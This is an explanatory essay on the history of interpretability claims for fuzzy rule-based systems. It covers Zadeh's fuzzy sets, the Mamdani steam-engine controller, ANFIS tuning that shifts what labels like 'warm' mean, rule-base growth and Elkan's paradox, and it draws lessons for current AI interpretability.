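# Fuzzy-systems interpretability and its lessons for claims of understandable AI

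## Fuzzy rules and the promise that people could read them

A fuzzy system is a computer model made of if-then rules whose conditions use everyday words, such as "if temperature is high then reduce heating". Engineers have used them since the 1970s to run kilns, trains and household appliances, and later to make predictions from data. From the start, their makers claimed they had an advantage over other kinds of model because a person could read the rules and understand what the system would do.

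The claim that people could read fuzzy rules raises a question now common in artificial intelligence, which is what researchers have shown when they call a model understandable. They may have shown only that its description is short. Or they may have shown that the words in the description mean the same to a reader as they do in the computation, that a reader can predict what the model will do, or that a reader can find and fix a fault in it. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Fuzzy systems are useful for studying the difference because they have a long record. Until about 1990, people mostly wrote the rules by hand. After that, programs increasingly derived them from data, and researchers had to argue again that people could read them.

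### Sets with degrees

The mathematics comes from Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who was already known for his work on conventional systems theory. In ordinary set theory, a thing either belongs to a set or does not. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, pointed out that many of the classes people think with have no sharp boundary. Dogs are plainly animals and rocks plainly are not, but starfish and bacteria are harder to place. A *fuzzy set* is a set to which things belong by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and its *membership function* is the curve that gives each value's degree of membership. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, for example, Zadeh gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1.

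He described such an assignment as precise but subjective. Once somebody has fixed the curve, every calculation that uses it is exact, but the mathematics doesn't require that person to give the number 10 a degree of 0.2 rather than 0.4. The degree is also not a probability, because there is no hidden fact about whether 10 is "really" much greater than 1. It measures how well the description fits the number, and here the fit is poor. Zadeh also defined counterparts to the logical connectives. The degree to which something is "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees in A and B, the degree to which it is "A or B" is the larger, and the degree to which it is "not A" is 1 minus its degree in A.

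Eight years later, in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) used these definitions to describe whole systems. He began from what he called the principle of incompatibility, which holds that as a system grows more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both precise and significant, until, past some threshold, the two qualities almost exclude each other. He was thinking of economies, societies and other systems that involve people, and he thought the equations of mechanics were the wrong tool for them. He proposed describing such systems in words, as people do. A *linguistic variable* takes words or sentences as its values, so the values of height might be "tall", "not tall" and "very tall". A fuzzy set defines the meaning of each value. For whole numbers from 1 to 10, Zadeh defined "several" so that 5 and 6 belong fully,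 4 and 7 to degree 0.8, and 3 and 8 to degree 0.5. Conditional statements such as "if x is small then y is very large" then describe the relations between variables.

Zadeh's programme met fierce opposition. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, quote the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who thought that Zadeh's proposals could be "severely, ferociously, even brutally criticized" on technical grounds. The principle of incompatibility is an informal observation that no theorem supports. Even if it is true, it gives only a reason to summarise a complex system in words and does not ensure that any particular summary is good. Zadeh himself wrote that an if-then statement with fuzzy terms has a precise meaning, provided that somebody has first defined the terms precisely as fuzzy sets.

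### A heater with three rules

A heater controller whose only input is room temperature, between 0 and 40 °C, shows how the parts of a fuzzy system fit together. It uses three *linguistic terms*, which are words attached to fuzzy sets. Together, the three sets form a *fuzzy partition*, meaning that they cover the whole temperature range. The full list of rules, one for each term, is the *rule base*.

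| If temperature is | Membership function | Then set heater to | Degree at 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | falls in a straight line from 1 at 0 °C to 0 at 20 °C | 100% | 0.25 |
| warm | rises from 0 at 0 °C to 1 at 20 °C, then falls to 0 at 40 °C | 40% | 0.75 |
| hot | rises in a straight line from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 40 °C | 0% | 0 |

A temperature of 15 °C is three-quarters of the way from 0 to 20, so it is "warm" to degree 0.75 and "cold" to degree 0.25. Each rule counts to the degree that its condition holds, and the controller takes the average of the three settings weighted by those degrees:

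(0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% + 0 × 0%) / (0.25 + 0.75 + 0) = 55%

Repeating the calculation at other temperatures gives the heater's full behaviour. The setting starts at 100% when the room is at 0 °C, drops by 3 percentage points for each degree up to 20 °C, where it is 40%, and then drops by 2 points for each degree until it reaches zero at 40 °C. Three short rules thus produce a continuous control curve. Someone who has only the rules can tell that the heater works harder in a colder room, but would also need the membership functions and the averaging method to work out that it runs at 55% at 15 °C.

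The weighted average is a shortcut that works because each rule's conclusion is a fixed number. The Delft University of Technology lecture notes *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* call this kind of system a singleton model. Its rules are the simplest kind of *Takagi-Sugeno rule*, whose conclusion is a formula in the inputs. In a *Mamdani rule*, the conclusion is a linguistic term, such as "heater is moderate", with its own membership function over the possible heater settings.

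Full Mamdani inference therefore takes more steps. For each rule, the program finds the degree to which the condition holds, using the smallest degree where "and" joins several conditions. It cuts off the top of the curve for that rule's conclusion at that height. It then lays the clipped curves over one another and keeps the highest value at each heater setting. The result is a fuzzy set of heater settings. A last step, called defuzzification, reduces this set to a single number, often the centre of gravity of the shape.

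The choice of last step can change the behaviour a good deal, even if the wording of the rules stays the same. Suppose the heater's rules conclude with "high", "moderate" and "off", and the curve for "moderate" is symmetrical about 40%. At 15 °C the program clips "moderate" at 0.75 and "high" at 0.25. A program that uses the centre of gravity will choose a setting above 40%, and how far above depends on the widths of the curves. A program that picks the setting with the highest degree will choose exactly 40%, and the rule about cold rooms will have no effect until the temperature drops below 10 °C, where "cold" overtakes "warm" and the output jumps.

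### The steam engine

The first fuzzy controller, which chose the action with the highest degree of membership, ran a model steam engine at Queen Mary College, London. It grew out of a failed attempt at machine learning. Assilian had set out to build controllers that would learn to run the engine from a human operator's example, as he described in his 1974 doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*. They learned slowly and badly. He concluded that operators hold good control policies in words but cannot turn them into consistent numerical actions for a machine to copy. According to Gaines and Shaw, a controller that started from nothing failed to learn before the engine ran out of water. Assilian and Abe Mamdani therefore decided to give the program a starting strategy in words, using Zadeh's method.

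In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) report that the starting strategy, set up in words, worked far better than they had expected. Gaines and Shaw add that further learning only made the control worse.

Every ten seconds the program received the pressure error (the gap between the engine's pressure and its target), the speed error, and the recent change in each. It then calculated how much to change the heat and the throttle. The linguistic terms were labels such as "positive big" and "negative small", each defined by a row of numbers. For the pressure error, "positive big" was zero over most of a 14-step scale and then 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 at the last four steps. Assilian, who was also the human operator whose knowledge the rules expressed, divided the engine's possible states into regions and wrote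 a rule for each. The heater and the throttle had 11 rules each. One heater rule called for a large cut in heat when the pressure was far above target and not already falling quickly.

In the first runs, the pressure climbed well towards its target and then wavered around it. A monitoring program had recorded which rules contributed to each action and what the combined fuzzy output looked like, and Assilian used this record to find a faulty heater rule. The rule kept the heat constant whenever the pressure was near the target and changing little in either direction, so a pressure slightly too low and slowly falling would keep falling. Assilian narrowed the rule to cases with no real change, added four rules for slow drift and strengthened two others. He also deleted two throttle rules that sometimes kept the speed just short of its target. With 15 heater rules and 9 throttle rules, the pressure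 response was so close to that of a conventional digital controller that Assilian found it difficult to choose between them.

He made all these repairs to the rules and left the definitions of the words alone. Many rules use "positive big", so changing its row of numbers alters all of them, and their author has to examine each one again. The thesis also advises against letting a program learn the membership degrees, because that would defeat the linguistic purpose of the method. In the 1990s, much of the field let programs learn them anyway.

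The experiment is good evidence that a person can find a fault in a small rule base and repair it in one round. But the person in this experiment had written the rules, and Assilian thought that an operator without the monitor's record would probably have had great difficulty correcting them. The experiment did not test whether a second engineer, given the printed rules, could have done the same.

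### Words above, curves below

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar explain in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that every fuzzy model has two levels. The upper level contains the rules, with their linguistic terms and connectives such as "and" and "then". The lower level contains the membership functions and the arithmetic that carries out the connectives, and it alone determines what the model does. The link between a word and its fuzzy set is formally arbitrary, so long as the same word always stands for the same set. An engineer could swap the labels "cold" and "hot" throughout the heater's rules and definitions without changing how the heater behaves, but the swapped labels would confuse readers.

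For this reason, Alonso and colleagues separate two qualities that are often both called "interpretable". *Readability* is how easy a model's description is to read, which depends mostly on its size and structure. *Comprehensibility* is whether the reader takes the description to mean what it means in the model's computation. Swapping the labels leaves the heater's three rules just as readable but no longer comprehensible.

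A manual for human workers shows how much can depend on the lower level. Gaines and Shaw reproduce instructions for lime kiln operators, written without any thought of fuzzy logic. The operator should increase the fuel if the temperature in the burning zone is slightly low, but reduce it if the temperature is drastically low. Such rules are evidently a natural way to pass on a skill, but they are useless or even harmful to somebody who does not know where "slightly" ends, because the correct action reverses there. A trainee can learn that boundary at the kiln, but a computer program needs it as a set of numbers, and a person reading the program's rules needs to understand "slightly" the same way.

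In the early systems the two levels usually went together, because one expert supplied both. According to Alonso and colleagues, researchers from 1965 to 1990 built fuzzy models mainly from expert knowledge, using a few simple linguistic variables and Mamdani rules. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (1976), the proceedings of a workshop that Mamdani helped to organise, contains about eight papers on fuzzy control that grew out of the steam-engine work as industry began to take an interest. *Fuzzy Control of the Activated Sludge Wastewater Treatment Process* (Tong, Beck and Latten, 1979) evaluates a fuzzy controller for a common method of treating sewage. The controller drew on a plant manager's operating experience instead of the process model that conventional design would have required, and Latten himself managed a treatment works at Norwich.

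Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives a later example that has the same character. An expert in textile dyeing described how the colour yield of polyester depends on the temperature of the dye bath, the dyeing time and the concentration of dye. Eight rules were enough:

| Rule | Temperature | Time | Concentration | Colour yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
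| 1 | low | low | low | very low |
| 2 | medium | any | high | high |
| 3 | high | any | low | medium |
| 4 | low | high | low | very low |
| 5 | high | any | high | very high |
| 6 | medium | low | high | medium |
| 7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 8 | low | low | high | low |

A newcomer to dyeing can learn from this table in a minute that more heat and more dye give a stronger colour. Rules 1 and 4 differ only in time and have the same result, so more time does not help when the bath is cool and has little dye. A careful reader will also notice that the table has no rule for a medium temperature with little dye, or for a long, cool bath with plenty of dye. In those cases the model relies on whatever neighbouring rules partly apply.

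Rules 2 and 6 are harder to read correctly. Both apply to a short bath at medium temperature with plenty of dye, but rule 2 gives a "high" yield and rule 6 a "medium" one. Ordinary fuzzy inference applies both rules in full and combines their conclusions, so with the heater's weighted average the prediction would fall midway between the two. Most people would instead take rule 6 as an exception that overrides rule 2. Even with only eight rules, written by an expert, a reader can understand every word and still predict the wrong output.

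Hüllermeier gives two reasons to think that models of this kind are still understandable. A model that an expert has built is close to what she already has in mind, and it is usually small, with only a few input variables. He presents this as a reasonable supposition and reports no test with readers. He also warns that once the expert has given her informal rules, somebody must still choose a fuzzy set for each term, the operations for "and" and "then", an inference procedure and a defuzzification method. These choices interact in complicated ways, so a model that does not behave as intended at first can be hard to fix.

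### What readability was for

Few researchers before 1990 wrote about interpretability as a subject because they assumed fuzzy systems were inherently interpretable. Alonso and colleagues later listed the purposes it was meant to serve: integration, interaction, validation and trust.

An expert should be able to compare the rules with her own knowledge, see whether they contain anything new, and combine the two. She can do this only if she understands the rules. The dyer, for example, would notice at once if a rule linked a higher concentration of dye to a weaker colour. But if "high concentration" covers a different range in the model from the one she has in mind, she may approve a rule that she would reject if she saw the numbers.

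Users should also be able to correct a model, either by editing the rules or by redrawing the curves. Assilian noted that the rules are an unordered list, so an engineer can add or delete one without rearranging the rest, whereas adding or deleting a node in a decision tree is inconvenient. This makes the rules easier to edit, but the effect of an edit on the output still depends on every other rule that applies in the same situation, as the dyeing rules show.

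A third purpose was to find faults, by which Alonso and colleagues mean rules that conflict with common sense because the data were misleading or an automatic search for good rules got stuck. Gaines and Shaw connect this purpose with the ability of expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, to explain their conclusions. A doctor using MYCIN, which gave advice on infections, could ask "why?" and see the rule or the whole chain of rules behind a conclusion. Gaines and Shaw argue that fuzzy logic suits such questions better than probabilistic logics do, because it does not combine evidence from many places into one number.

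Their argument holds where the program takes minima and maxima, because a single rule then sets the degree of each possible conclusion and the program can display that rule. It is weaker for systems that average. The full explanation of why the heater is at 55% is that 25 points come from the rule for "cold" and 30 from the rule for "warm". With three rules that is still a good explanation, but following it already takes arithmetic as well as reading.

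Alonso and colleagues consider trust the most important purpose, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a human expert is responsible for the decision. They write that readable rules can convince people with no training in modelling that a system is reliable. But a tidy rule base may persuade people whether or not the system is reliable. Checking, correction and fault-finding each give a reader some chance to discover that the system is wrong, so they provide a basis for trust that the look of the rules does not.

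Researchers make a related promise about two current approaches to artificial intelligence. The designers of an *inherently interpretable model* intend its structure to serve as its explanation, as the makers of fuzzy systems intended their rules to do. The second approach concerns neural networks, which are models whose behaviour comes from a very large number of learned numerical settings. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains such a network after training by its internal parts and their causal roles, often with the help of a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

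## How fitting rules to data changed what their words meant

Assilian had advised against letting a program learn the membership degrees, but by the 1990s researchers had good reasons to do so. Hüllermeier names several. Experts find it hard to turn what they know into a complete and consistent set of rules, a difficulty called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Correcting the finished rules by hand is also slow. When records of a process's inputs and outputs already existed, a program could fit a model to them instead. Some models also have to change continuously as new measurements arrive, and no expert could keep up.

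Researchers also wanted more accurate predictions. In 2003, Casillas, Cordón and colleagues wrote in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling* that most recent work had maximized accuracy with little attention to whether anyone could interpret the result. Researchers usually improved accuracy by *tuning*, in which a program adjusts the membership functions or the rules to reduce the model's prediction error. According to *Adaptation of Fuzzy Inferencing*, by Arabshahi, Marks and Reed, a program can tune the position, width, shape and number of the membership functions, the rules themselves, and even the operations that stand for "and" and "or".

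### Moving the curves

*ANFIS* (Jang, 1993) introduced the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which became one of the most popular tuning methods. It can start from rules a person has written and adjust them to fit examples of inputs and correct outputs. Jang and Sun explain in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* (1995) that the standard procedure for training neural networks works for any model whose output changes smoothly with its numerical settings, and a fuzzy system can be such a model.

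ANFIS calculates a prediction in five layers. It finds the degree to which each input belongs to each fuzzy set, multiplies these degrees to get the strength of each rule, divides each strength by the total, multiplies each rule's conclusion by its share, and adds up the results. With the heater's three rules, this is the weighted average from the previous section. To tune the curves, the program measures the total squared error over the examples and changes each setting a little in the direction that reduces it:

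E = Σ (correct output − model's output)²

Δα = −η × ∂E/∂α

Here α is any number that shapes a membership function, such as the temperature at which "warm" peaks. The derivative ∂E/∂α is the rate at which the error changes as α increases, and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step.

At 25 °C the original heater runs at 30%. Suppose a record gives 35% as the correct output, so the squared error is 25. For each degree that the peak of "warm" moves up from 20 °C, the output at 25 °C rises by about 0.375 percentage points. The derivative of the squared error is therefore −2 × 5 × 0.375, or −3.75. In one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves the peak to 20.375 °C, and the output at 25 °C rises to about 30.14%. The program adjusts the other settings in the same way and repeats the process many times, without taking into account what people mean by "warm".

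ANFIS alternates between adjusting the curves and adjusting the rules' conclusions. To adjust the conclusions, it holds the curves fixed and uses least squares, a standard statistical method that finds the best values in one calculation. According to Jang and Sun, training would take ten times longer without least squares.

Jang and Sun tested ANFIS on the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic sequence of numbers that researchers use as a benchmark. The model had to predict the value six steps ahead from four past values. With two fuzzy sets for each input, it had 16 rules, and it trained on 500 examples. On the next 500, its typical error was 0.7% of the series' standard deviation, compared with 2% for a neural network and 4% for a polynomial. ANFIS had 104 adjustable numbers, while the network had about 540. Jang and Sun took the other methods' results from an earlier paper and copied its set-up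 as closely as they could, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one in which the same people run every method.

Tuning can badly mislead someone reading the rules. Suppose a program tunes a heater's rules on records from a room where, on some winter afternoons, the sun shone directly on the thermometer. The readings were high, but the rest of the room was cold and people kept the heater on. The program leaves "cold" as it was. It turns "warm" into a triangle that starts at 22 °C and peaks at 34 °C, and "hot" into one that starts at 15 °C and peaks at 28 °C, with both ending at 40 °C. "Hot" now peaks at a lower temperature than "warm".

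| Temperature | Degree of "cold" after tuning | Degree of "warm" after tuning | Degree of "hot" after tuning | Heater before tuning | Heater after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 100% |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 40% | 0% |
| 28 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 24% | 13% |
| 34 °C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

After tuning, the printed rules still set the heater to 100% if the temperature is cold, 40% if it is warm and 0% if it is hot, but "warm" now peaks at a higher temperature than "hot". A room at 20 °C is "hot" only to degree 0.38, but no other rule applies there, so the heater switches off. Between 22 and 34 °C, the heater's output rises with the temperature. The rules are as readable as they were before tuning, but they are no longer comprehensible, because someone who had only the rules would expect the output to fall.

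Pekaslan, Chen and colleagues, in *Performance and Interpretability in Fuzzy Logic Systems* (2020), found a less extreme change in meaning in a working system. They predicted the Mackey-Glass series from nine past values and described each value with the same seven terms, including "medium". After ANFIS tuning, "medium" had different curves for the first and last of the nine values, even though both come from the same series. If each term ends up with a different curve for each input, the seven words have 63 meanings.

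### A separate vocabulary for every rule

In some fuzzy systems, which Casillas and colleagues call *approximate*, each rule has its own fuzzy sets instead of drawing on a shared list of terms. Suppose the heater also measures humidity and has one rule for warm, dry air and another for warm, damp air. If both rules use the same "warm", and the records fit best with a peak at 18 °C in dry air and 24 °C in damp air, the program has to compromise on a single peak. An approximate system can use both peaks, so it fits the records better. It can also place rules only where there are examples, which keeps the number of rules down.

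The reader can then no longer assume that a word means the same thing in every rule. With five inputs and three shared terms for each, someone who has studied the 15 curves can read any number of rules. An approximate system with five inputs and 20 rules can have 100 different curves. In a small system, a reader can still interpret a curve that peaks at 18 °C as "about 18 °C", so Casillas and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people cannot interpret such sets at all. But she is then reading numbers, and the words no longer help her. An approximate system may even seem easier to read because it has fewer rules.

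### Formulas in place of words

Takagi-Sugeno rules, which end in a formula, came from an effort to generate rules from data systematically. A formula lets each rule follow a slope within its region, while a constant gives only one level. In the Mackey-Glass test, 80 of the 104 adjustable settings belonged to the formulas, five for each rule. Jang and Sun describe work by Stokbro and colleagues in which a closely related network predicted the same series better with formulas than with constants, though both versions had the same number of adjustable settings.

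Casillas and colleagues accept that such rules are much more accurate but say they obscure the action each rule recommends. A two-term version of the heater shows that the formulas can even indicate the wrong direction. As the temperature T rises from 0 to 40 °C, "cold" falls linearly from 1 to 0 and "hot" rises linearly from 0 to 1.

| If temperature is | Heater setting (%), with constants | Heater setting (%), with formulas |
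|---|---|---|
| cold | 100 | 100 + T |
| hot | 0 | T − 40 |

Both versions give the same setting at every temperature, 100 − 2.5T. At 20 °C, for example, both rules apply to degree 0.5, so the setting is the average of 100 and 0 in the version with constants and of 120 and −20 in the version with formulas, which is 50 either way. The heater works less hard in a warmer room, but both formulas rise with temperature, so a reader would expect the opposite. Minimising prediction error alone does not favour the version with constants.

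Formulas can be clear when the conditions and the conclusions use different variables. Jang and Sun describe a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and has to work with poles of different lengths. The conditions refer only to the pole's length, and each conclusion is a control law that depends on the movement of the pole and cart. If only one rule applies, the controller uses that rule's law, and an engineer can check it separately. Someone who can read control laws can understand such a rule, but it is not written in the everyday language that the makers of fuzzy systems had promised.

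### Rule weights

A rule weight is a number that multiplies the strength of a rule. It lets a program reduce the influence of a rule that often gives bad predictions without changing words that other rules also use. If the program gives the heater's original rule for "warm" a weight of 0.5 and leaves the others at 1, the setting at 15 °C becomes

(0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 0.75 × 40%) / (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 64%

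instead of 55%. Halving the height of the curve for "warm" would have the same effect, so in this system no temperature is ever more than half warm. If a second rule used "warm" with a weight of 1, the word would in effect have two meanings, although the system would still list only one curve for it.

Some learning methods can also produce negative weights. If the rule for "warm", which recommends 40%, has a weight of −0.2, the same calculation gives a heater setting of 190%. A reader could not predict that from reading the rule.

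*Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Nauck, 2000) recommends that learning methods change the fuzzy sets directly instead of using rule weights. A word's whole meaning is then in its curve, where a reader can inspect it. The curve can still drift, as the heater with the sunlit thermometer shows.

### Why prediction error cannot protect the names

The names of the fuzzy sets do not enter the calculation, so changing them cannot change the prediction error. There are six ways to assign the names "cold", "warm" and "hot" to the heater's three curves, and all six have the same error if each rule keeps its curve and its conclusion. A low error is therefore no evidence that the names are right.

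Testing the model on new data does not show whether its labels still fit their membership functions. *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, MathWorks' documentation for a current commercial version of ANFIS, recommends checking the model against separate validation data and, if the validation error starts to rise during training, keeping the membership functions that gave the lowest error. This is a sensible precaution against curves that fit only the training examples, but swapping the labels "warm" and "hot" would leave the validation score exactly the same.

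Someone could swap the two names in the tuned heater so that "warm" again peaks below "hot". The rules would then set the heater to 0% when the temperature is warm and 40% when it is hot. These better names would make the fault obvious to any reader, who might then discover that the thermometer had been in the sun.

The program starts from an expert's sensible curves and changes them in small steps, so the words often stay close to their original meanings. Jang and Sun also point out that, because each rule covers only part of the input range, training can correct one part of the model with little effect on the rest. But small steps add up, and the program does not check whether a curve still fits its name.

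If the rule for "warm" always recommends 40%, tuning fits "warm" to the temperatures at which 40% helps to match the records. Those are the temperatures people call warm only if the expert's rule was true. If it was false, the program can reduce the error by changing what "warm" means, without changing the wording of the false rule.

### Fuzzy systems that are also neural networks

Supporters of fuzzy systems often contrasted them with neural networks, which they called black boxes because people could not see why a network gave a particular answer. In *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, Jang and Sun (1993) showed that a fuzzy system and one kind of neural network, the radial basis function network, can be the same function. Each internal unit in such a network has a centre, a point in the input space, and responds more strongly the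 closer the input is to that point. The network combines the units' output values, weighting each by how strongly its unit responds.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, quote the five conditions for the equivalence:

- The network has as many internal units as the fuzzy system has rules.
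- Each rule's conclusion is a constant.
- The membership functions within each rule are Gaussian curves, which are smooth and bell-shaped, and have the same width.
- The fuzzy system multiplies degrees of membership to find the strength of a rule.
- Both models combine their results in the same way, either by a weighted average or by a weighted sum.

The equivalence follows from the way exponentials multiply. Suppose that a rule applies when temperature x is about c and humidity y is about d, and that both curves have width σ. The strength of the rule is

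exp(−(x − c)²/σ²) × exp(−(y − d)²/σ²) = exp(−[(x − c)² + (y − d)²]/σ²)

The left side multiplies two degrees of membership. The right side is the response of a network unit whose centre is the point (c, d), because the expression in square brackets is the squared distance from that point.

Andersen and colleagues objected that the equivalence can fail during training. They took a fuzzy system with two inputs, two terms for each input and four rules, so that two rules shared each curve. The matching network has four units, whose centres lie at the corners of a rectangle. Ordinary training moves each centre separately, so the centres stop forming a rectangle. Translating the trained network back into rules then takes eight curves instead of four, and if one of the original terms was "hot", the new system has two definitions of it. They proposed stricter conditions that keep the centres on a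 grid. Jang replied, in a response printed with their letter, that he and Sun had meant only that the two models compute the same outputs, and that the problem disappears if each rule has its own curves. The fuzzy system that stays equivalent to the network throughout ordinary training is therefore an approximate one, which has no shared vocabulary.

If the same function can be both a fuzzy system and a neural network, it makes little sense to call it transparent in one case and a black box in the other. Any advantage of the fuzzy version has to come from its description, which uses a few shared words whose meanings the reader knows. Once tuning has changed those meanings, calling the model fuzzy does not make it easier to understand. By the same reasoning, a small radial basis function network with well-placed centres is as easy to explain as a small rule base.

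The result does not cover neural networks in general. In the most common kind, each unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs rather than their distance from a centre, so its activity does not translate into a condition such as "temperature is about 20 °C and humidity is about 50%".

### From producer to consumer

By 2017, Hüllermeier was calling the interpretability of learned fuzzy models a myth. He argued that fuzzy models built from data with the methods of the time were no easier to interpret than other models, and often harder. One reason was that an accurate model usually needs many rules. Another was that the data are a random sample, so a different sample or a few unusual measurements could produce different fuzzy sets. He saw no reason to assume that everyday words would fit such sets, or that different users would understand the words in the same way. Designers also rarely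 said how they would present the model. Showing the curves that define the sets might overwhelm users with technical detail, but showing only the words meant assuming that they fitted the sets.

Learning from data also changed the human from the model's "producer" to its "consumer". An expert who writes a rule can choose curves to match what she means by its words, but when she receives the same rule from a learning program, she has to supply the meanings herself. Assilian could repair his steam-engine controller partly because he had written its rules and defined its words. Somebody who receives the tuned heater would probably approve the rule "if hot then 0%" because it is true under their own meaning of "hot".

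Hüllermeier's statement that learned fuzzy models are no more interpretable than any others is a judgement, because he did not measure how well people understood any of these models. It may be wrong for particular models. He thought the claim that they are more interpretable had so little support partly because interpretability is hard to measure. His narrower claim, that researchers cannot assume a learned model is understandable just because expert-written ones were, does not need such measurements. It follows from the fact that renaming the fuzzy sets does not change the prediction error.

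The main reply is that careful design can preserve the meaning of the words. Hüllermeier himself describes a mixed approach, in which an expert writes the rules and a program fits the numbers, and says it worked well for the textile-dyeing model. This keeps the rules sensible, but the program still chooses the curves, so the meanings of the words can change. A safer method, which Jang and Sun mention as an option, is to fix the curves and let the program fit only the conclusions. In the room with the sunlit thermometer, the program would then have raised the setting in the rule for "hot" above 0%, and a reader would have seen the change.

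Pekaslan and colleagues tested another way to protect the curves, a method called ADONiS that leaves both the rules and the curves unchanged. ADONiS estimates how noisy the recent measurements are and treats each new measurement as a range of possible values, with a wider range when there is more noise. When ADONiS and ANFIS systems were both built from clean data, ADONiS was much less accurate on clean test data, about equally accurate with light noise, and clearly more accurate with heavy noise. But the researchers had chosen the seven original sets simply to divide the range evenly, so the words had little everyday meaning to preserve. They also did not test whether readers understood either system. Other designers let the curves move within limits, for example by requiring that "warm" always peak at a lower temperature than "hot".

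## Why accurate rule bases grew too large to read

A designer who requires "warm" to peak below "hot" keeps the two words in order, but the reader may still face far too many rules. The simplest way to build a rule base from data is to lay out a grid, with one rule for every combination of terms. The heater needs only three rules because it has one input. If it also measures humidity, with three terms of its own, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and every further input multiplies the total again. With k terms for each of d inputs,

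number of rules = k^d

| Inputs | Rules with 2 terms per input | Rules with 3 terms per input | Rules with 5 terms per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 625 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

Each rule in the largest of these rule bases has ten conditions. Someone who read one rule every ten seconds without a break would need about three years to finish them all.

Experts can avoid some of this growth because they know what to leave out. The textile-dyeing table uses three terms for temperature and two each for time and concentration, so a full grid would have 12 rules. The expert wrote eight, three of which apply at any dyeing time. Such shortcuts are harder to build into a program that fits rules to data. Hüllermeier explains that each rule covers only a small, roughly box-shaped part of the input space, and that rules cannot flexibly exploit independence between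 variables. He adds that the number of rules grows exponentially, or nearly so, even if the program places them around clusters of examples instead of on a grid.

### Many rules apply at once

A large rule base is harder to use because neighbouring terms in a fuzzy system overlap, so a reader can't just look up the one rule that applies to her case. A room at 15 °C is "cold" to degree 0.25 and "warm" to degree 0.75, so two of the heater's rules apply. If the air is also "dry" to degree 0.4 and "damp" to degree 0.6, four rules apply.

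If the system multiplies membership degrees to find each rule's strength, as ANFIS does, the rule for warm, damp air has a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. This is the strongest of the four rules, but it supplies less than half of the weight in the average. With d inputs and two overlapping terms on each, up to 2^d rules apply at once, or 1,024 for ten inputs.

Suppose a case with ten inputs fits one rule very well, so that each condition holds to degree 0.9 and the neighbouring term to degree 0.1. The rule's strength is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The strengths of all 1,024 rules add up to 1, so the best-fitting rule supplies 35% of the weight and the other 1,023 supply the rest. If each condition holds only to degree 0.75, the best rule's share is less than 6%. The best rule may still be a fair guide to the result if the neighbouring rules have similar outputs, but a reader has to check those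 rules to find out.

Casillas and colleagues describe one remedy, reducing the overlap between neighbouring fuzzy sets so that each rule acts more on its own. This makes a single rule easier to interpret. But the output then has to change from one rule's conclusion to the next over a narrower range of inputs, so the model loses some of the smoothness that made fuzzy rules attractive.

### Any accuracy, with enough rules

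In the early 1990s Li-Xin Wang, Bart Kosko and others proved that fuzzy systems are universal approximators. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε > 0, there is a fuzzy system whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point in the range.

Suppose a system like the heater uses overlapping triangles for its terms and constants for its conclusions. It can match the target exactly at the peak of each triangle and connect those points with straight lines. Adding triangles brings the peaks closer together, and for a smooth target the worst-case error shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Going from 3 terms to 21 makes that distance ten times smaller and the worst-case error a hundred times smaller. This takes only 18 extra rules with one input, but with four inputs the grid grows from 81 rules to 194,481.

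The universal approximation theorems establish that a suitable fuzzy system exists, but they don't limit its number of rules or require its fuzzy sets to match words that people use. Neural networks are universal approximators too, so the result gives no reason to prefer a fuzzy system. A supporter of fuzzy systems could truthfully say that they can be as accurate as anyone wants and that people can read them, but the guarantee of accuracy depends on having no limit on the number of rules, and people can read only the systems with few.

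### Elkan's paradox

The fuzzy systems that worked in practice were small. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, reported that a typical fuzzy controller had fewer than 100 rules and often fewer than 20. The paradox in the title was that fuzzy logic succeeded in many products while its foundations remained under attack. Nearly all the successes were controllers, Elkan noted, although most theoretical papers were about reasoning. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers, using the abstracts as a guide, and found no report of an expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty.

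Elkan attributed the controllers' success to four features that had little to do with fuzzy logic. They had few rules. The rules formed a flat list, so no rule's conclusion served as another rule's condition. Each rule linked sensor readings directly to an action, without a causal model of the process. Finally, engineers or programs tuned the numbers gradually over many trials. These features made it possible to work out which part of a system to change from its overall performance alone. Assilian's repair of the steam-engine controller fits this account. The controller had about two dozen rules, each acting directly on the heater or the throttle, so he could trace a pressure error to one rule. Elkan expected larger fuzzy systems to run into the problems that other rule-based systems already had, such as rule bases that take ever more time to maintain.

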